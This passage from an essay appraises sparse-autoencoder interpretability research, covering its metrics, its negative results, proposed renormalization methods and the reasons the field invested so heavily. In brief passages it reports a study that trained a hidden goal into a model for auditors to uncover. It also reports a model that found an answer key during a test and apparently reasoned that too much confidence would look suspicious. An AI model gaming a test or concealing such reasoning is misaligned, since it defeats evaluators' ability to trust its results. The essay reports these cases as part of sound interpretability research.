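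Gao disagrees that researchers can't measure progress on ambitious work. For example, they could replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations of its features, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. He sees an incentive problem, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older one that met a looser standard.

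A skeptical reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The reader also asked why the aim should be called ambitious if it shrinks to explanations that are merely more reliable, but liked most of the projects Gao described. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many people should work on each approach, as was DeepMind's charge of over-investment.

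### What the effort produced

Sparse autoencoders can be defended even if they never provide a complete understanding of a model. Students working with DeepMind's team used them to study why models make things up, and found latents that respond to whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. The autoencoder's training hadn't specified this distinction. Steering with these latents made a model invent answers when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" when it could have answered.

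Marks and others trained a hidden goal into a model and asked investigators who did not know the goal to find it, which they did with the help of sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues think highly of this exercise but point out that the investigators also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so parts of their work resembled a clever text search. An auditor of a real model might have no such documents.

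The work on large models also tested how well dictionary learning works at scale, which outsiders could not have done. A reader defended Anthropic against Casper by arguing that independent researchers could test robustness or compare methods but could not train a dictionary on Claude. If Anthropic had not tried, people might still believe that the method only works on toy models, or that it would solve everything at scale. This justifies a few expensive experiments much better than dozens of small changes to the autoencoder's design.

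Researchers also had to train many dictionaries to get some of the negative results, such as the findings that a dictionary's contents vary between runs and that better reconstruction is a poor guide to usefulness. These lessons have value only if later projects use them, and a group of physicists and AI researchers has proposed a way to make that happen.

### The toy model as an example to copy

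In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) treat the path from the toy model to sparse autoencoders as a case study in good research. They credit it with a close link between theory and experiment, ideas borrowed from another field, fast work, a clear purpose, and a tool that works on large models. They also criticize it because the meaning of "feature" changed from a known property of the toy model's input to a learned direction in a dictionary. They add that the dictionaries are not unique or complete, and that their latents may not reflect how the model computes.

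They want to repeat the process with renormalization, a set of methods that physicists use to describe a system at different scales. These methods average out the finest details, then adjust the remaining description so that it still predicts the large-scale measurements. After many repetitions, some quantities become more important and others less so. Greenspan and colleagues see a parallel in feature splitting, where a small dictionary has one latent for scientists and a larger one has separate latents for Einstein and Turing.

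The plan is to train a new toy model on artificial data with a known hierarchy, then build a general tool that extracts features from real models at a chosen level of detail. Ideally, the tool would come with a guarantee that the details it leaves out can't change behavior that matters for safety. Physicists know of quantities that fade at larger scales but still affect the result, so Greenspan and colleagues list these among the ways the plan could fail.

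Their account simplifies the history. They write that mainstream researchers adopted sparse autoencoders less than a year after the toy-model paper. Conjecture reported its first tests within three months, but the two studies that made the method well known appeared in September and October 2023, about a year after the toy-model paper. They also leave out Anthropic's failed attempt to remove superposition during training and the earlier use of dictionary learning on BERT.

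The larger risk is that Greenspan and colleagues will repeat the mistake made with sparse autoencoders, which researchers adopted quickly, before anyone had checked whether the tool beat simple methods at a practical task. They do plan to test whether removing fine details harms a model's performance, which is a stricter check than reconstruction alone. But their list of things to copy doesn't include an early comparison with simpler methods, the step that DeepMind's team most regretted leaving out.

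### How Scott Alexander retold the story

Alexander followed his 2023 essay on monosemanticity with a 2026 guide on Astral Codex Ten. In it, he calls the discovery that combinations of neurons stand for concepts the field's "first big breakthrough", after which "tens of millions of dollars" arrived. By 2024 and 2025, he writes, everyone was "back to feeling confused and miserable". Different teams got different results from the same AI, and the latent for God turned out to fire on vaguely religious texts and sometimes on unrelated ones. He now calls sparse autoencoders "muddled and subjective" but good enough for some everyday work, such as Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos Preview.

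The sequel corrects the first essay's optimism and drops the idea of a bigger AI hidden inside the real one, but its account of the failure is too simple. Alexander writes that strategies that worked on simple AIs failed on real language models. Yet dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet contained more abstract latents than those from the one-layer model. The disappointment came from unstable lists of latents, missed cases and poor results compared with simpler methods. He also dates the many-to-many picture to 2023, although the toy-model paper had presented it a year earlier and neuroscientists had discussed it for decades. A reader of both essays would see a breakthrough followed by a collapse, although many of the doubts had been public from the start.

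Most of the guide is about other methods, several of which drew attention as enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to read another model's activations and describe them in ordinary English. When Claude Mythos Preview came across an answer key during a test, a verbalizer's description had the model thinking that too much confidence would "look suspicious". But the verbalizer is a black box too, and its descriptions may be guesses. A natural language autoencoder adds a check by turning the description back into activations. It replaces the list of latents with a written sentence, so nobody has to label thousands of directions. However, an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the sentence accurately describes the model's reasoning.

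The Jacobian lens starts from the words a model might output. To find a direction for "France", researchers calculate how much a small increase in each number in a middle layer would raise the model's tendency to output "France", then average the results over about a thousand prompts. If someone asks for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, this direction becomes active, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Replacing it with the direction for "China" changes the answer to "yuan". But the part of activation space that the lens covers contains a median of only 6–7% of the variance in a concept's vector.

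Other researchers returned to changing the model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) force most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This revives the 2022 hope of building models that are easier to read, but it restricts the connections instead of the activations. They report circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for some behaviors. In a well-known 2022 study, a behavior about as complex took more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. The comparison is uneven because the new models are trained to be simple, while the older study explained an existing model.

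### Why so many people worked on it

The explanation for the field's investment in sparse autoencoders that has the best evidence is that they came with easy metrics. Nanda described his team's thinking as "this is a number and we can try to do better on this". This is a firsthand account of why one influential group continued, given after the group had changed its mind. Nanda and colleagues also admit to liking "fancy" methods, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's suggestion that reverse engineering attracts people who like neat theories.

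The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which appeared within weeks of each other in 2024, gave researchers a better reason to continue by removing an obvious doubt about whether the method would work at scale. Google released free dictionaries that August, which made the method much cheaper for everyone else. These events came so close together that we can't tell which one caused any rise in the number of papers in 2025.

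Prestige is a plausible explanation but harder to establish. Casper complained that each Anthropic paper came with many promotional posts from the company and its staff, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers have had too much influence. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for more work on interpretability and gave Olah the central role in its history of the field. This shows that a famous company promoted the work, but not that anyone chose a project because of that promotion.

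Explanations of superposition probably had the most influence at the beginning, since Conjecture's researchers credited the toy-model paper with inspiring their first project. They account less well for the work on dictionaries in 2024. Nanda already doubted the paper's geometry before his team spent a year on dictionaries, so that geometry can't have misled him. But people who learned about superposition from the paper may have assumed that a language model has a true list of features, as a toy model does because its designers wrote one. This would have made a complete dictionary seem closer than it was.

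Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it mattered a lot | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Easy metrics | Fewer papers on autoencoder design once people learn that the curve predicts little | The share of such papers fell between 2024 and 2026, in a small and selective sample |
| Free tools | Projects cluster on models with released dictionaries and begin soon after each release | Many of the 2025 comparisons used Gemma 2, but good counts of users are missing |
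| Prestige | Similar results get more follow-up work when a famous company publishes them | Cunningham's and Anthropic's 2023 papers came out a month apart but differed in depth and presentation |
| Success at scale | Many projects begin soon after May 2024, even on models without free dictionaries | Publication dates are too imprecise to show this |
| Persuasive explanation | People who learned about superposition from an explainer choose dictionary learning more often than similar people who did not | A few personal accounts |

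The 2021 work on BERT used dictionary learning and had a good demonstration and a famous co-author, Yann LeCun of Facebook's AI laboratory, but it had no theory of superposition and no argument about safety. It did not start a similar wave of research, which suggests that those strengths were not enough. This case can't show whether the lack of a theory or the lack of a safety argument mattered, and the difference may also be because far fewer people were studying the insides of language models in 2021.

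Training programmes could collect better evidence by randomly assigning students to study either superposition or linear probes first, then comparing the projects they choose. Applications to these programmes from 2022 to 2024 may also show what people had read and why they wanted to work on autoencoders. Neither source would explain the decisions of the large laboratories, which paid for the most expensive dictionaries. The best evidence about those decisions would be planning documents written before the results were known, especially any that include a probability of success or criteria for stopping.
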